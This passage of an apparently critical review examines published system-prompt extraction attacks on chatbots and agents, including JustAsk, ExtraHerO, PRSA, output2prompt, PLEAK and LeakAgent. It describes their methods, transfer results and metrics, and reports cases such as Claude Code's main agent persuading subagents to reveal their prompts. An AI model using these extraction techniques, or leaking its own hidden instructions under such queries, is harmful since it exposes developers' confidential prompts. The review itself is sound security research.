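JustAsk's design assumes that every target has a hidden system prompt, which may not be true of all 41. A company that sells a chatbot writes a system prompt for it, but someone who calls a model through an API normally supplies their own, as Zheng and colleagues did when they tested defences. If the caller supplies none, the provider may still insert one, or the model may see only the user's message. In the second case there is no system prompt to extract, and a model that describes its own guidelines must be drawing on its training.

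Several of the results fit this explanation. The strategy that contributed most often, with 67 uses, was to ask the model to reflect on itself, which is a natural way to get a self-description whether or not the model has a system prompt. The 11-turn attack on GPT-5.2-codex produced what the paper calls a complete "fictional template", which a model can write from general knowledge of what system prompts look like.

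It is harder to believe that extraction succeeded for the 11 models that named the wrong developer, because a company would hardly tell its own model in a system prompt that a competitor built it. Five of the 11 named OpenAI. Zheng and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to training data that contains output from other companies' models. This explanation is convincing, and it means that at least this part of the recovered text did not come from a hidden prompt. Three of the 11 models corrected their answer when the agent gave them information about the API they were running on.

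Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention in *System Prompt Open*, an online gallery of the extracted prompts, that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 sometimes began its answer with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt and then corrected itself. A model can therefore produce another product's genuine system prompt, and a reader who didn't recognize the text would take it for the model's own.

This doubt applies much less to the 13 texts in the upper grades, since a model is less likely to invent specific rules and repeat them under different questions. An attacker also may not care where the description comes from, because an accurate account of the model's rules helps in planning a jailbreak even if those rules are in its weights rather than in a prompt. In that case, though, the attack has revealed the model's trained behaviour, and a developer could not have prevented it by protecting a prompt.

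A control experiment could settle much of this. Anyone can run the 23 open-weight models locally with an empty system prompt. If JustAsk still reached a consistency of 0.7, the score would not be evidence of a hidden prompt.

### Checks against known prompts

To check whether the extracted text was invented, Zheng and colleagues compared some of their extractions with prompts from other sources. The text that JustAsk extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had an embedding similarity of 0.89 to the system prompt that xAI, Grok's developer, has published. It also reproduced the prompt's markup, a principle about truthfulness and details about a paid subscription. A generic self-description would not contain the markup or the subscription details, so this is strong evidence that the agent recovered a real prompt. However, Grok was an easy target because it disclosed its instructions without resistance,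 which the researchers suspect xAI intended. The study's only verbatim extraction also came from Grok.

The other comparison involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 at the time. Claude Code has a main agent and several subagents with their own system prompts, for tasks such as searching files, running commands and planning. The main agent disclosed its system prompt when the researchers asked for it, but the subagents refused when the main agent passed them the same request. The researchers then told the main agent to use extraction strategies, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts.

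The attacker and its targets belonged to the same product. Zheng and colleagues argue that this kind of attack exploits trust between agents, because a subagent relies on the main agent to explain its situation. A developer who protects each prompt only against users would overlook attacks from the main agent.

The five extracted prompts total 6,973 tokens and range from 439 to 2,181 tokens each. The paper's introduction attributes all 6,973 to the main agent, but the detailed results list only 1,707 for that agent.

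The package users install contains Claude Code's prompts, and a group called Piebald AI had recovered them by decompiling it. For the Explore subagent, which searches files, the extracted prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled one. Both contain the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. Explore has the shortest of the five prompts, so it is probably one of the easier cases.

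A better test became possible in March 2026, when a file in a public software registry exposed Claude Code's source code. The extractions dated from January, so they could not have drawn on the leak. *System Prompt Open* reports that the extracted texts were 85–95% accurate. One extraction missed only one item in a list of restrictions. Another added reasons that were not in the source, and a third left out an instruction to be thorough and changed the wording on output format. The worst missed two sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on code style. A text with such gaps seems unlikely to be 85% accurate unless the measure gives little weight to omissions. Still, the check confirms that most of the recovered content was real.

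A third argument relies on structure. Zheng and colleagues note that companies are known to rank their system prompts above user messages, and report that 91% of the extracted prompts explicitly state priorities. Their full results don't support that figure, because they show a priority order for only about a dozen of the 41 models. The ranking is also public knowledge, so a model could describe it even if its system prompt doesn't mention it.

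### Does agreement track accuracy?

The comparisons with Grok and Claude Code cover two products that certainly had a hidden prompt. For the other models, the evidence that extraction worked is the correlation of 0.94 between consistency and true similarity. The researchers found this correlation in tests on four models with known prompts, taking measurements at three points in each conversation. The table gives the middle and final measurements.

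| Model | Consistency, middle | True similarity, middle | Consistency, end | True similarity, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Consistency and accuracy both rise over a conversation, and this alone would produce a high correlation across the 12 measurements. The correlation calculated from the published values is about 0.99, not 0.94. But the four models' final values also rank them in the same order on both measures, which is modest evidence that consistency tracks accuracy.

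But the correlation does not justify the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a consistency of exactly 0.70 midway through the conversation, when the similarity to its true prompt was only 0.58. The agent could have stopped there and recorded a success under the 41-model study's rule. Consistency was higher than true similarity in all 12 measurements, and the gap was widest around the threshold.

The choice of known prompts may also have made the test too easy. For their defence experiment on the same four models, Zheng and colleagues built the prompts from identities and guidelines that they had extracted in the 41-model study. If they used the same prompts here, the prompts were based on what such models already say about themselves. A model could score well by giving its usual self-description, without copying anything from the prompt. Prompts with invented names and unusual rules would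 rule this out, because a model could learn those details only from the prompt.

### What adaptation adds

The adaptive part of JustAsk mattered little for most of the 41 models. If extraction succeeded on the first attempt for 85% of them, only about six models required a second, and the agent had no earlier failures on the target to learn from until then. The researchers report that 86% of the successful extractions used only single-message strategies, but their full results list a longer conversation for at least eight of the 41 models, which would put that share at about 80%. By either count, a fixed list of single messages might have worked nearly as well on most targets.

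In the June revision, Zheng and colleagues compared the full system with a plain request on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Attempts | Plain request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.867 |

With three attempts, asking directly worked better than the full system. Two more attempts raised the full system's score by 0.11 but did not improve the direct request's score. One would expect this from a method that uses its first attempts to find out which strategies work. If so, an attacker limited to a few queries would do better to ask directly, while one with more queries would gain from adapting.

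The experiment covers only one model, though, so the crossover between three and five attempts may not apply to others. The strategies can't improve on a plain request if the target discloses its prompt when asked, and they might need far more than five attempts if it refuses every direct request. JustAsk allows up to 20 attempts, which leaves room for such targets, but the comparison with a plain request stops short of 20. An adaptive attack's score can also vary from run to run because both the attacker and the target answer with some randomness.

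## Extraction from agents with long prompts and hidden output

An agent's system prompt has to describe every tool the model may use. The prompt for AppAgent, which operates a smartphone, includes its role, its task, and a description of each gesture with its parameters and an example. In a commercial product, such a prompt can be thousands of tokens long. The agent's reasoning may also be hidden, so the attacker sees only its final answer or its actions.

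A perfect copy is unlikely at this length. Even a model that copies each token correctly with 99.9% probability reproduces a 4,000-token prompt without error only 2% of the time. Length may affect partial copies less, because a model can make a mistake and continue copying.

### Five levels of complexity

In a pilot study for ExtraHerO, Li and colleagues tested how longer prompts and hidden output affect a simple attack that asks for the prompt directly. They assembled 150 system prompts in five levels:

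| Level | Contents | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role | 100 |
| 2 | Role, plus an output format or tools | 250 |
| 3 | Role, format, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | Level 3 plus defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Prompts from real products, with all these components | Some over 4,000 |

GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the first four levels. The prompts for level 5 came from deployed services and public collections of leaked prompts. The researchers plotted five similarity scores, all of which fell gradually from level to level, but did not state the values.

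Length may not be the main cause of the decline. Higher levels also contain more kinds of material, level 4 adds defences, and level 5 comes from a different source. Earlier studies, mostly on shorter prompts, found no consistent effect of length.

To test hidden output, the researchers had the model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate parts, and a script passed only the final answer to the attacker. The scores fell again, especially sentence-level similarity. This restriction is mild, because the attacker still receives text, and a model that repeated its prompt in the final answer would leak as much as before. Some of the leaks must therefore have been in the hidden parts, unless the required format changed what the model wrote.

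### Working backwards from ordinary answers

An attacker can infer a prompt without asking for it, because the model's ordinary answers also depend on it. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to infer a prompt from the probabilities that the target assigns to every possible next token. Few services reveal these probabilities, but some let users add a bias to chosen words. A program can then recover the probabilities by finding the bias at which each word becomes the most probable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and ten queries per word, this would take 320,000 queries for one prompt.

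output2prompt needs only text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov send an application four ordinary requests about what it is, what users can ask it, when they might use it and how it differs from ChatGPT. Each request produces 16 short items, so the attacker collects 64. An encoder turns each item y into vectors, and a decoder uses all of them to write the most probable prompt, token by token. The input to the decoder is

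h = Enc(y₁) ⊕ Enc(y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ Enc(y₆₄)

Encoding the items separately saves computation. If the items are equally long, comparing every token with every other token across all 64 items would require 64 times as many comparisons. The whole model has 222 million parameters and took four hours to train on one graphics processor.

The training data consisted of 25,000 prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real GPTs. On new prompts from the same source, the extractions had an average embedding similarity of 0.98 and a BLEU score of 36.8 out of 100. On the prompts of real GPTs, similarity was 0.90, but BLEU was only 6.4. This suggests that output2prompt tends to recover an application's purpose but not the developer's wording.

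The researchers also varied the length of the hidden prompt:

| Average prompt length (tokens) | Average extraction length (tokens) | Embedding similarity | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 173 | 0.978 | 24.7 |
| 192 | 182 | 0.978 | 36.7 |
| 277 | 191 | 0.977 | 26.6 |
| 433 | 204 | 0.974 | 14.0 |

The extractions stay close to 200 tokens, the length of the training prompts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov take the steady similarity as evidence that the extractions capture the essence of a prompt of any length. But an extraction less than half as long as the original has almost certainly lost detail, and the loss barely lowers embedding similarity.

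Output2prompt can't recover instructions that don't affect the answers it observes. The researchers give the example of a prompt that makes an assistant act as a historian until the user enters a keyword, and as a futurist afterwards. Without the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instructions. It may also fail to reproduce worked examples in a prompt exactly. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a later method that needs only five outputs and no training, but it too is limited to the information in the outputs.

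### PRSA

Sellers on prompt marketplaces usually show buyers one example input and its output. In *PRSA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct a prompt from one such example. When the example input was a mobile phone, GPT-3.5's unaided guess was a prompt for advertising a mobile phone. The true prompt was a template for any product, and it asked for a colloquial tone, an attractive title, emoji and tags. The guess missed these requirements and mistook the buyer's input for part of the prompt.

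PRSA addresses both errors in four steps:

1. The attacker collects about 50 public prompts from the target's category, such as advertising or travel, each with one example.
2. A language model guesses each prompt from its example. The program runs the guesses, compares their outputs with the originals, and notes which features, such as tone or structure, the guesses most often get wrong.
3. The language model describes how the target's example output handles these features, and writes a prompt that asks for them.
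4. The program looks for words in this prompt that are close in meaning to the example input. It tries replacing different numbers of them with placeholders, and keeps the version whose output is most like the original.

In an ablation on six categories, the outputs of the copy and the original had an average semantic similarity of 0.80 with the full method, 0.71 without steps 2 and 3, and 0.68 without step 4.

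Yang and colleagues measure success by the outputs a copied prompt produces. They run the copy and the original three times on each of two test inputs, which is a small number for a test of behaviour, and compare the outputs for meaning, syntax and structure. They scale the scores by how much the original's own outputs vary. A copy succeeds if it scores at least 0.75 for both meaning and syntax and 0.9 for structure.

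The researchers bought 360 prompts from the marketplace PromptBase. PRSA succeeded on 46.1% of the GPT-4 prompts and 31.7% of the GPT-3.5 prompts, or 38.9% overall. The paper's abstract gives only the GPT-4 figure. The best rival method succeeded on 17.8% and 8.3%, respectively. On 100 popular GPTs with protective instructions, PRSA succeeded on 52%, output2prompt on 39% and PLEAK on 31%. PLEAK tended either to fail or to recover the prompt very well.

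One of these GPTs, a mathematics tool called Math, has an undocumented feature that starts a story in ASCII art when the user enters the number 4 in calculator mode. PRSA uncovered this feature, and the developer confirmed it. PRSA can also prompt interactive applications to describe themselves, which may be how it found the feature, since ordinary answers would seldom reveal it.

Yang and colleagues explain their results by mutual information, which measures how much the output Y reduces uncertainty about the prompt P:

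I(P; Y) = H(P) − H(P | Y)

H(P) is the attacker's uncertainty about the prompt P before seeing the output Y, and H(P | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Successful attacks tended to have higher mutual information, which is the difference between the two. PRSA may therefore fail when answers mostly reflect the user's question, as in simple question answering.

Hidden output is an obstacle because it can reduce the same quantity. If a service applies a filter f to the output Y, then I(P; f(Y)) ≤ I(P; Y), because filtering cannot add information about the prompt P. An attacker can't infer what the filter has removed, but can choose queries that make more of the prompt appear in the visible output.

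### Recovering the prompt part by part

ExtraHerO uses a template to divide the prompt into the agent's role, task, input format, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. It revises its query after each reply until replies add almost nothing new. Li and colleagues argue that text recovered earlier helps extract the remaining parts, because a model tends to stay consistent with what a conversation already contains.

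The template also gives the attack a description of a typical system prompt in advance. This should raise the similarity scores even if the details are wrong, particularly since GPT-4o wrote many of the test prompts from templates with similar parts. It is unclear how much of the similarity comes from the target's replies. One way to check would be to have a language model fill in the template from the application's name alone. Keyword scores are a better guide here, because the template doesn't contain the names of a particular product's functions.

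### Results on GPT-4o

The table shows average scores on the 150 prompts. T-GPS, from *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025), revises a draft prompt to match an output already collected. In the completion attack, the attacker asks the model to continue a supposed system prompt.

| Attack | Sentence similarity (0 to 100) | Structural keywords (%) |
|---|---|---|
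| Direct request | 49.8 | 16.5 |
| Completion attack | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| output2prompt | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| PRSA | 62.6 | 4.8 |
| T-GPS | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| ExtraHerO | 75.1 | 30.9 |

The abstract reports an average improvement in fidelity of 12.5% on chatbots. This figure is ExtraHerO's lead over PRSA in sentence similarity, so it is a difference of 12.5 points, not a relative improvement of 12.5%. ExtraHerO leads on both measures but still misses more than two thirds of the keywords on average.

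The full attack's keyword score varies greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Its 11-point lead over the completion attack is still about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average is less certain, because the full attack scores 30.9% here, 21.5% in the ablation and 49.9% in another test without a defence. Different subsets of prompts could explain these differences.

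The comparison also seems unfair to PRSA and T-GPS. Li and colleagues write that they gave both attacks the target's answer to a request to introduce itself. But in the published examples, both attacks reconstruct something like output2prompt's four requests instead of the hidden prompt, apparently because they were given the answers to those requests. For an inventory bot, PRSA produced instructions to write four sections of numbered points, the last one comparing the bot with another system. output2prompt was limited in a different way, because its original version writes at most 256 tokens and cannot reproduce a 4,000-token prompt.

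### Results on six screen-operating agents

Li and colleagues also tested two phone agents, two web agents and two PC agents. In these tests, the attack comes from a website rather than from the user. The site displays the attack query, the agent reads it from the screen, and the attacker reads what the agent types into a text field. If the agent refuses, the attacker starts a new session, whereas a refusal in the chatbot tests counts as a failure.

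This set-up avoids much of the problem of hidden output because the attacker still receives the text the agent types, even though the agent's reasoning stays hidden. An agent that could only tap and scroll would be much harder to attack this way.

| Agent | Sentence similarity, ExtraHerO | Sentence similarity, best rival | Keywords (%), ExtraHerO | Keywords (%), best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
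| MobileAgent (phone) | 82.5 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 0.0 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 82.5 | 65.4 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Browser Use (web) | 86.2 | 71.6 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| SeeAct (web) | 78.0 | 68.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent-S (PC) | 86.8 | 63.8 | 34.6 | 8.7 |
| UFO (PC) | 79.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 | 3.3 |

ExtraHerO's average lead in sentence similarity is 13.2 points, not the 12.2% stated in the abstract. One of the underlying figures is probably wrong, because PRSA's six fidelity scores on MobileAgent and SeeAct are identical to two decimal places.

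Sentence similarity can be high on the agents too, even when an attack recovers little. The direct request recovered no keywords from any of the agents, but its average similarity was 57. It scored 52.6 on AppAgent, where the published example of its output only repeats the attacker's instruction.

ExtraHerO's keyword scores average 32%, about the same as on the chatbot, but range from 4% to 77%. Li and colleagues attribute the low score on SeeAct to its very wordy tool descriptions, which a compact extraction can't match. Some keyword comparisons may also be inexact. On Agent-S, ExtraHerO's 34.62% corresponds to 9 of 26 keywords and T-GPS's 8.70% to 2 of 23, which suggests the researchers scored the two attacks against different lists.

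An extraction can be useful even if its keyword score is low. ExtraHerO scored only 33.3% on AppAgent, but it recovered the names and parameters of the functions for tapping, typing, long presses and swiping, as well as the possible directions and distances of a swipe.

The agents, like the chatbots, ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is no longer a leading model. The language models in the experiment may also have seen some of the test prompts during training, because Browser Use publishes its code on GitHub and many level 5 prompts came from public collections. The findings still rest on a single preprint, without independent replication.

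### Copying the behaviour

Li and colleagues also compared the answers that the copied and true prompts produce, because a copied prompt with different wording can still reproduce an application's usual behaviour.

On chatbots, ExtraHerO led the best rival by only 2.3 points. The ten test questions were general enough for any application, such as what the assistant's role is or how it would approach a task. They would rarely test a specific rule, such as the inventory bot's rule to forecast demand when stock falls below ten units.

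To test the attacks on agents, the researchers used 100 web tasks from Mind2Web and compared both the model's internal text and its final action. Most rival attacks scored fairly well on the text, because GPT-4o can understand a task without the right system prompt, but failed completely on the actions. ExtraHerO led by an average of 34.3 points in behaviour. Actions are a stricter test because the copied prompt has to use functions that the agent's software recognizes. If the software accepts "tap" but the copied prompt specifies "click", the model may choose the right button and still give an invalid command.

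ExtraHerO also did better on the paper's third measure, usefulness for later attacks. On the chatbot, a prompt injection succeeded 76.7% of the time with the prompts ExtraHerO extracted and 13.3% of the time without any, although the two versions of the injection also differed in wording.

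## Transfer between models and re-tests on newer ones

Most attackers cannot optimize a query on the application they want to attack, so they optimize it on a substitute and hope that it also works on the target. Old results raise a similar problem because companies replace their models so often that a query tested in 2024 may now be run against a model that did not exist then.

### PLEAK's queries on other models

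Hui and colleagues optimized queries on each of four open models and sent them to applications running on the other three. The shadow prompts and the hidden prompts both came from the collection of ChatGPT role descriptions, so only the model changed. The table gives substring-match scores. When the source and target models are the same, the score comes from the main experiment.

| Queries optimized on | Target: GPT-J | Target: OPT | Target: Falcon | Target: LLaMA-2 |
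|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| OPT | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.933 |
| Falcon | 0.807 | 0.996 | 0.969 | 0.787 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.992 |

The published table has the source models in the columns instead.

The twelve transferred scores average 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the four same-model scores. The size of the drop depends on both the source and target models. OPT repeated nearly every prompt whichever model the query came from, and queries from LLaMA-2 worked well on all the other models. Queries transferred worst from GPT-J to Falcon. Hui and colleagues write that this is the only pair below 0.8, but queries from Falcon also scored just under 0.8 on LLaMA-2.

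Queries optimized on another model can work better than queries optimized on the target. On exact match, which allows no text around the prompt, queries optimized on LLaMA-2 scored 0.933 on Falcon, while Falcon's own queries scored 0.595. The two sets scored almost the same on substring match, so both usually made Falcon repeat the prompt, but Falcon's own queries more often produced extra text around it.

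The four targets in the transfer test favoured the attack because they did not include Vicuna, the hardest target in the main experiment. Vicuna was also the one fine-tuned on conversations, as are the assistants behind most products.

### Transfer between kinds of prompt

An attacker also has to guess what the hidden prompt looks like. To test how much a wrong guess weakens the attack, Hui and colleagues optimized queries on one collection of prompts and used them against the other four. They don't name the model used in this test, and they again score the results by substring match.

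| Queries optimized on | Target: financial news | Target: Rotten Tomatoes | Target: role descriptions | Target: SQuAD2 | Target: SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | – | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.905 | 0.972 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.995 | – | 0.992 | 0.886 | 0.987 |
| Role descriptions | 0.758 | 0.529 | – | 0.725 | 0.994 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.996 | – | 0.958 |
| SIQA | 0.432 | 0.233 | 0.982 | 0.725 | – |

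The original caption leaves it unclear which side is the source, but the averages in the paper's text settle it.

Transfer can work much better in one direction than in the other. Queries optimized on SIQA, the short questions about social situations, recovered 23% of the film-review prompts, while queries optimized on film reviews recovered 99% of the SIQA prompts. The researchers attribute this to the structure of the prompts, since the financial and film-review prompts contain an instruction followed by solved examples, and the other three collections contain only instructions. Queries optimized to extract both parts worked on every collection. Prompt length is a poor explanation, because SQuAD2 prompts are nearly four times as long as the film-review prompts, yet queries optimized on SQuAD2 scored 0.241 on film reviews.

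Substring match may exaggerate these failures. It scores an attempt as 0 if the model copies the instruction but stops where the examples begin, even though the attacker has learned what the application does.

A further test changed both the model and the kind of prompt, using queries optimized on SIQA with one model to attack role descriptions on another. The average score fell to 0.76. Either change alone lowered the score less. It was 0.982 when only the kind of prompt changed from SIQA to role descriptions, and 0.89 when only the model changed. The biggest loss was for queries moved from Falcon to GPT-J, which scored 0.807 when optimized on role descriptions but 0.392 when optimized on SIQA. Role descriptions were also the easiest collection to attack with queries optimized on other collections, so SIQA queries moved between models would probably do much worse on film reviews.

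### LeakAgent's queries on other models

Nie and colleagues tested transfer on more recent models. They took the five best queries that each of LeakAgent, PromptFuzz and ReAct-Leak had found on one of six models, and sent them to the other five models without further training.

Queries from open models were much less effective on closed ones. When queries were moved from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, the similarity score fell by an average of 37.7% across the three methods, and by 26.4% for LeakAgent. Scores fell by only 14.1% on average when queries were moved from closed models to open ones, and some queries improved. For example, ReAct-Leak's queries from GPT-4o scored 30.5% higher on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers' explanation is that a query that overcomes strong safety training will usually overcome weaker training too.

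These percentages compare a query's score on the new model with its score on the old one. The score can fall because the query suits the new model badly or because the new model resists all queries, and the percentages don't separate these causes. A better comparison is with queries optimized on the new model. LeakAgent's queries scored 0.718 on Llama 3.1 8B, so a fall of 26.4% leaves about 0.53 on GPT-4o. The queries it trained on GPT-4o scored 0.745, so training on the target model helped.

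Training directly on Claude 3 Haiku seems to have hurt LeakAgent's performance there. Its queries from Llama 3.1 8B lost only 5.6% when transferred to Claude, which leaves a score of about 0.68, while the queries it trained on Claude scored 0.530. By the same calculation, ReAct-Leak's queries from GPT-4o scored about 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B, more than LeakAgent achieved after training on that model. These results suggest that LeakAgent did not find the best queries for either model. Its training is unstable, so a poor run could explain the Claude result.

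Transfer matters less for these attacks than for PLEAK, because an attacker who knows which model a product uses can run the search on that model.

### Optimized strings and model families

Other evidence on gradient-optimized text comes from prompt injection, where an attack succeeds if the model carries out the attacker's task, whether or not it reveals its system prompt. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings optimized with GCG on Qwen3-4B succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of attempts on other Qwen models. They largely failed on models outside that family, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates overstate how well the strings transfer, because the experiment used only 20 task pairs on which the attack had already worked on the source model.

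*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* reports an even steeper fall for GCG, from 58.6% to 5.55%, when the target changed to Llama 3.1. The paper's own search method fell from 71.6% to 44.4%, so an optimized attack can work on more than one model.

PLEAK's queries may transfer better than GCG's because they are partly readable. The examples in Hui and colleagues' paper are mostly English words and resemble clumsy instructions to repeat a text. Any model that follows instructions can act on such a request, whereas a string that exploits quirks of one model's weights has no meaning for another model to act on. This is a conjecture, since neither injection study tested PLEAK.

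Trend Micro tested PLEAK's transfer more broadly in 2025. It optimized strings on Llama models and tried them on ten targets: four Llama models with 3 to 405 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and two versions of Claude 3.5. The company wrote five system prompts, allowed three attempts per string, and judged by hand how much the output overlapped with the prompt. It found all ten models susceptible. The largest Llama model returned an exact copy of a prompt that contained a database version, a table name and the format of an access token.

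Calling a model "susceptible" is a weak claim when it was tested with several strings and three attempts per string. The company reports the success rates only in a graph, and five prompts are too few to measure them precisely. One of the five is a single sentence telling the model to protect a short secret, and extracting it is a different task from recovering a long text.

Trend Micro advises choosing a shadow model from the same family as the target. But its own strings, which it optimized on Llama, succeeded more often on Mistral models than on Llama models. The advice could still be right if Mistral models are generally less resistant to extraction. To test it, Trend Micro would have needed to optimize a second set of strings on a Mistral model and compare the two sets on the same targets.

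### Why PLEAK's scores differ between papers

Later studies that used PLEAK as a baseline report very different results from the original paper:

| Test | Shadow model | Hidden prompts | Targets | PLEAK's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues, main experiment | Same as target | Role descriptions, about 77 tokens | Five models of about 7 billion parameters | Substring match 0.673 to 1.000 |
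| Nie and colleagues | Same as target | Role descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Edit-based similarity 0.08 to 0.12, ROUGE 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Trend Micro | Llama models | Five handwritten prompts | Ten models | Some leakage from every model |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not named | One prompt of 1,168 tokens | DeepSeek V3, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Embedding similarity 0.454 to 0.766 |

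Nie and colleagues attribute their low scores to the targets, which are newer than those in the original PLEAK paper and include a much larger model. The different metric is not the cause, because any output that contains the whole prompt scores nearly the maximum on their sliding-window similarity. If the score uses the share of words that need editing, a total failure gets about 0.05, so an average of 0.12 could include complete copies of at most 8% of the prompts. In the original paper, PLEAK recovered 99% of the role descriptions from LLaMA-2.

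Longer prompts don't explain the difference either, since both studies used role descriptions. A mismatched shadow model doesn't explain it, because PLEAK failed even when Nie and colleagues optimized and tested it on the same model, which is why they left it out of their transfer test. The decoding method may have contributed, but in the original paper it changed PLEAK's scores far too little to account for the rest of the difference.

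The remaining possible explanations are the newer models and the way the researchers ran the attack. Trend Micro's results suggest that newer models are not the whole explanation, because one of its strings made Llama 3.1 8B, which Nie and colleagues also tested, print its entire system prompt. Trend Micro searched more thoroughly, with about 6,000 shadow prompts and many starting points, whereas the LeakAgent study had 88 training prompts. Newer models may just require a longer search. The re-implementation may also differ from the original in a way that affects the results. For instance, modern chat models put special markers between the system prompt and the user's message, and a query optimized without these markers could fail when they are present.

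Nie and colleagues report PLEAK's scores only for newer models. Running the same version on LLaMA-2 would help show why it failed. If it failed there too, the problem would be the re-implementation or its settings. If it reproduced the original 0.992, the newer models would be the more likely cause.

The possible causes of the scores from Zheng and colleagues cannot be separated. Embedding similarity uses a different scale from the other two metrics, and the hidden prompt is six times as long as the average SQuAD2 prompt, the longest kind in the original experiments. At least three of the four targets have closed weights, so the shadow model must have differed from them. Within this test, though, the metric and the prompt stayed the same, so the fall from 0.766 on DeepSeek V3 to 0.454 on GPT-4o must be due to the targets themselves, how much they differ from the shadow model, or chance. Since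 unrelated prompts also score well above 0, PLEAK may have recovered almost nothing from GPT-4o.

### Handwritten queries against optimized and adaptive attacks

The same experiment compares JustAsk with three earlier attacks on four models. Each attack was allowed three attempts, and its score is the best embedding similarity to the true prompt. The attack that Zheng and colleagues label "Zhang et al." is output2prompt.

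| Target | Raccoon | JustAsk | PLEAK | output2prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.950 | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.461 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.551 | 0.548 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.454 | 0.360 |
| Change from DeepSeek V3 to GPT-4o | −26% | −3% | −41% | −22% |

Raccoon's fixed, handwritten queries have the highest average score, 0.84, compared with 0.76 for JustAsk. They score 0.198 higher than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3, 0.129 higher on Gemini Flash, the same on Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.026 lower on GPT-4o. PLEAK also scores slightly higher than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3.

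Zheng and colleagues instead emphasize the last row, arguing that the fixed attacks' scores drop sharply on better-protected models while JustAsk's stays stable. But JustAsk's score falls so little partly because it starts so low. The researchers also measure every attack's drop from its score on DeepSeek V3, which they call the easiest target, although JustAsk scored highest on Gemini Flash. Measured from its Gemini Flash score, JustAsk falls by 10%.

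The comparison uses a single hidden prompt and doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. In a separate experiment with three runs on each of six models, JustAsk's scores had standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.09. If scores vary by similar amounts here, JustAsk's lead on GPT-4o could easily be chance, while Raccoon's leads on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash are probably real for this prompt. Another prompt might produce a different ranking. The test also disadvantages output2prompt, which was originally limited to 256 tokens, because the hidden prompt has 1,168.

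The researchers reply that JustAsk can add any effective query to its strategies. They write that with Raccoon's queries added, it matches Raccoon on easy targets and exceeds it on harder ones, but they give no scores for this version on these four models. Adding the queries makes sense for an attacker, but much of the result on easy targets would then come from Raccoon's handwritten queries.

### What optimization adds

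Handwritten queries beat PLEAK on every model in both re-tests, whereas PLEAK won every comparison in its original paper. Nie and colleagues measured 0.45 to 0.71 for handwritten queries on the three open models where PLEAK scored at most 0.12. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the targets have changed. Some of the original targets were base models, but today's assistants can follow a request in plain English, so an optimized string is unnecessary when the model doesn't refuse.

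Even a plain request, with three attempts, scored 0.801 on Claude Sonnet 4, higher than all four attacks in the table. The two tests probably used the same hidden prompt, because JustAsk scored 0.756 in both.

Adaptation helps when an attack has more attempts, but variety seems to matter at least as much as the rule for choosing the next query. Zheng and colleagues compared JustAsk with a version that picks its strategies at random. With five attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, the full system scored 0.867 and the random version 0.757. With ten attempts, they scored 0.889 and 0.867. The plain request scored 0.801 in both cases. The selection rule therefore saved attempts, but random variation achieved most of the same gain with ten attempts.

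The six-model experiment suggests that JustAsk's strategies help modestly. It compared the full system with the same agent without the strategies, at five attempts each. The strategies raised the average score on five of the six models, by between 0.04 and 0.19, and lowered it slightly on Mistral Large. The gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Qwen 72B and Llama 4 Scout.

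The best evidence for optimization comes from LeakAgent, which trains on the target model itself. Its queries beat a set of 11 handwritten queries from earlier work on all six models that Nie and colleagues tested, with an average similarity of 0.70 compared with 0.50. However, that set was not Raccoon's collection, and Zheng and colleagues did not include LeakAgent in their comparison, so neither study shows whether LeakAgent's training would beat Raccoon's queries on the same targets.

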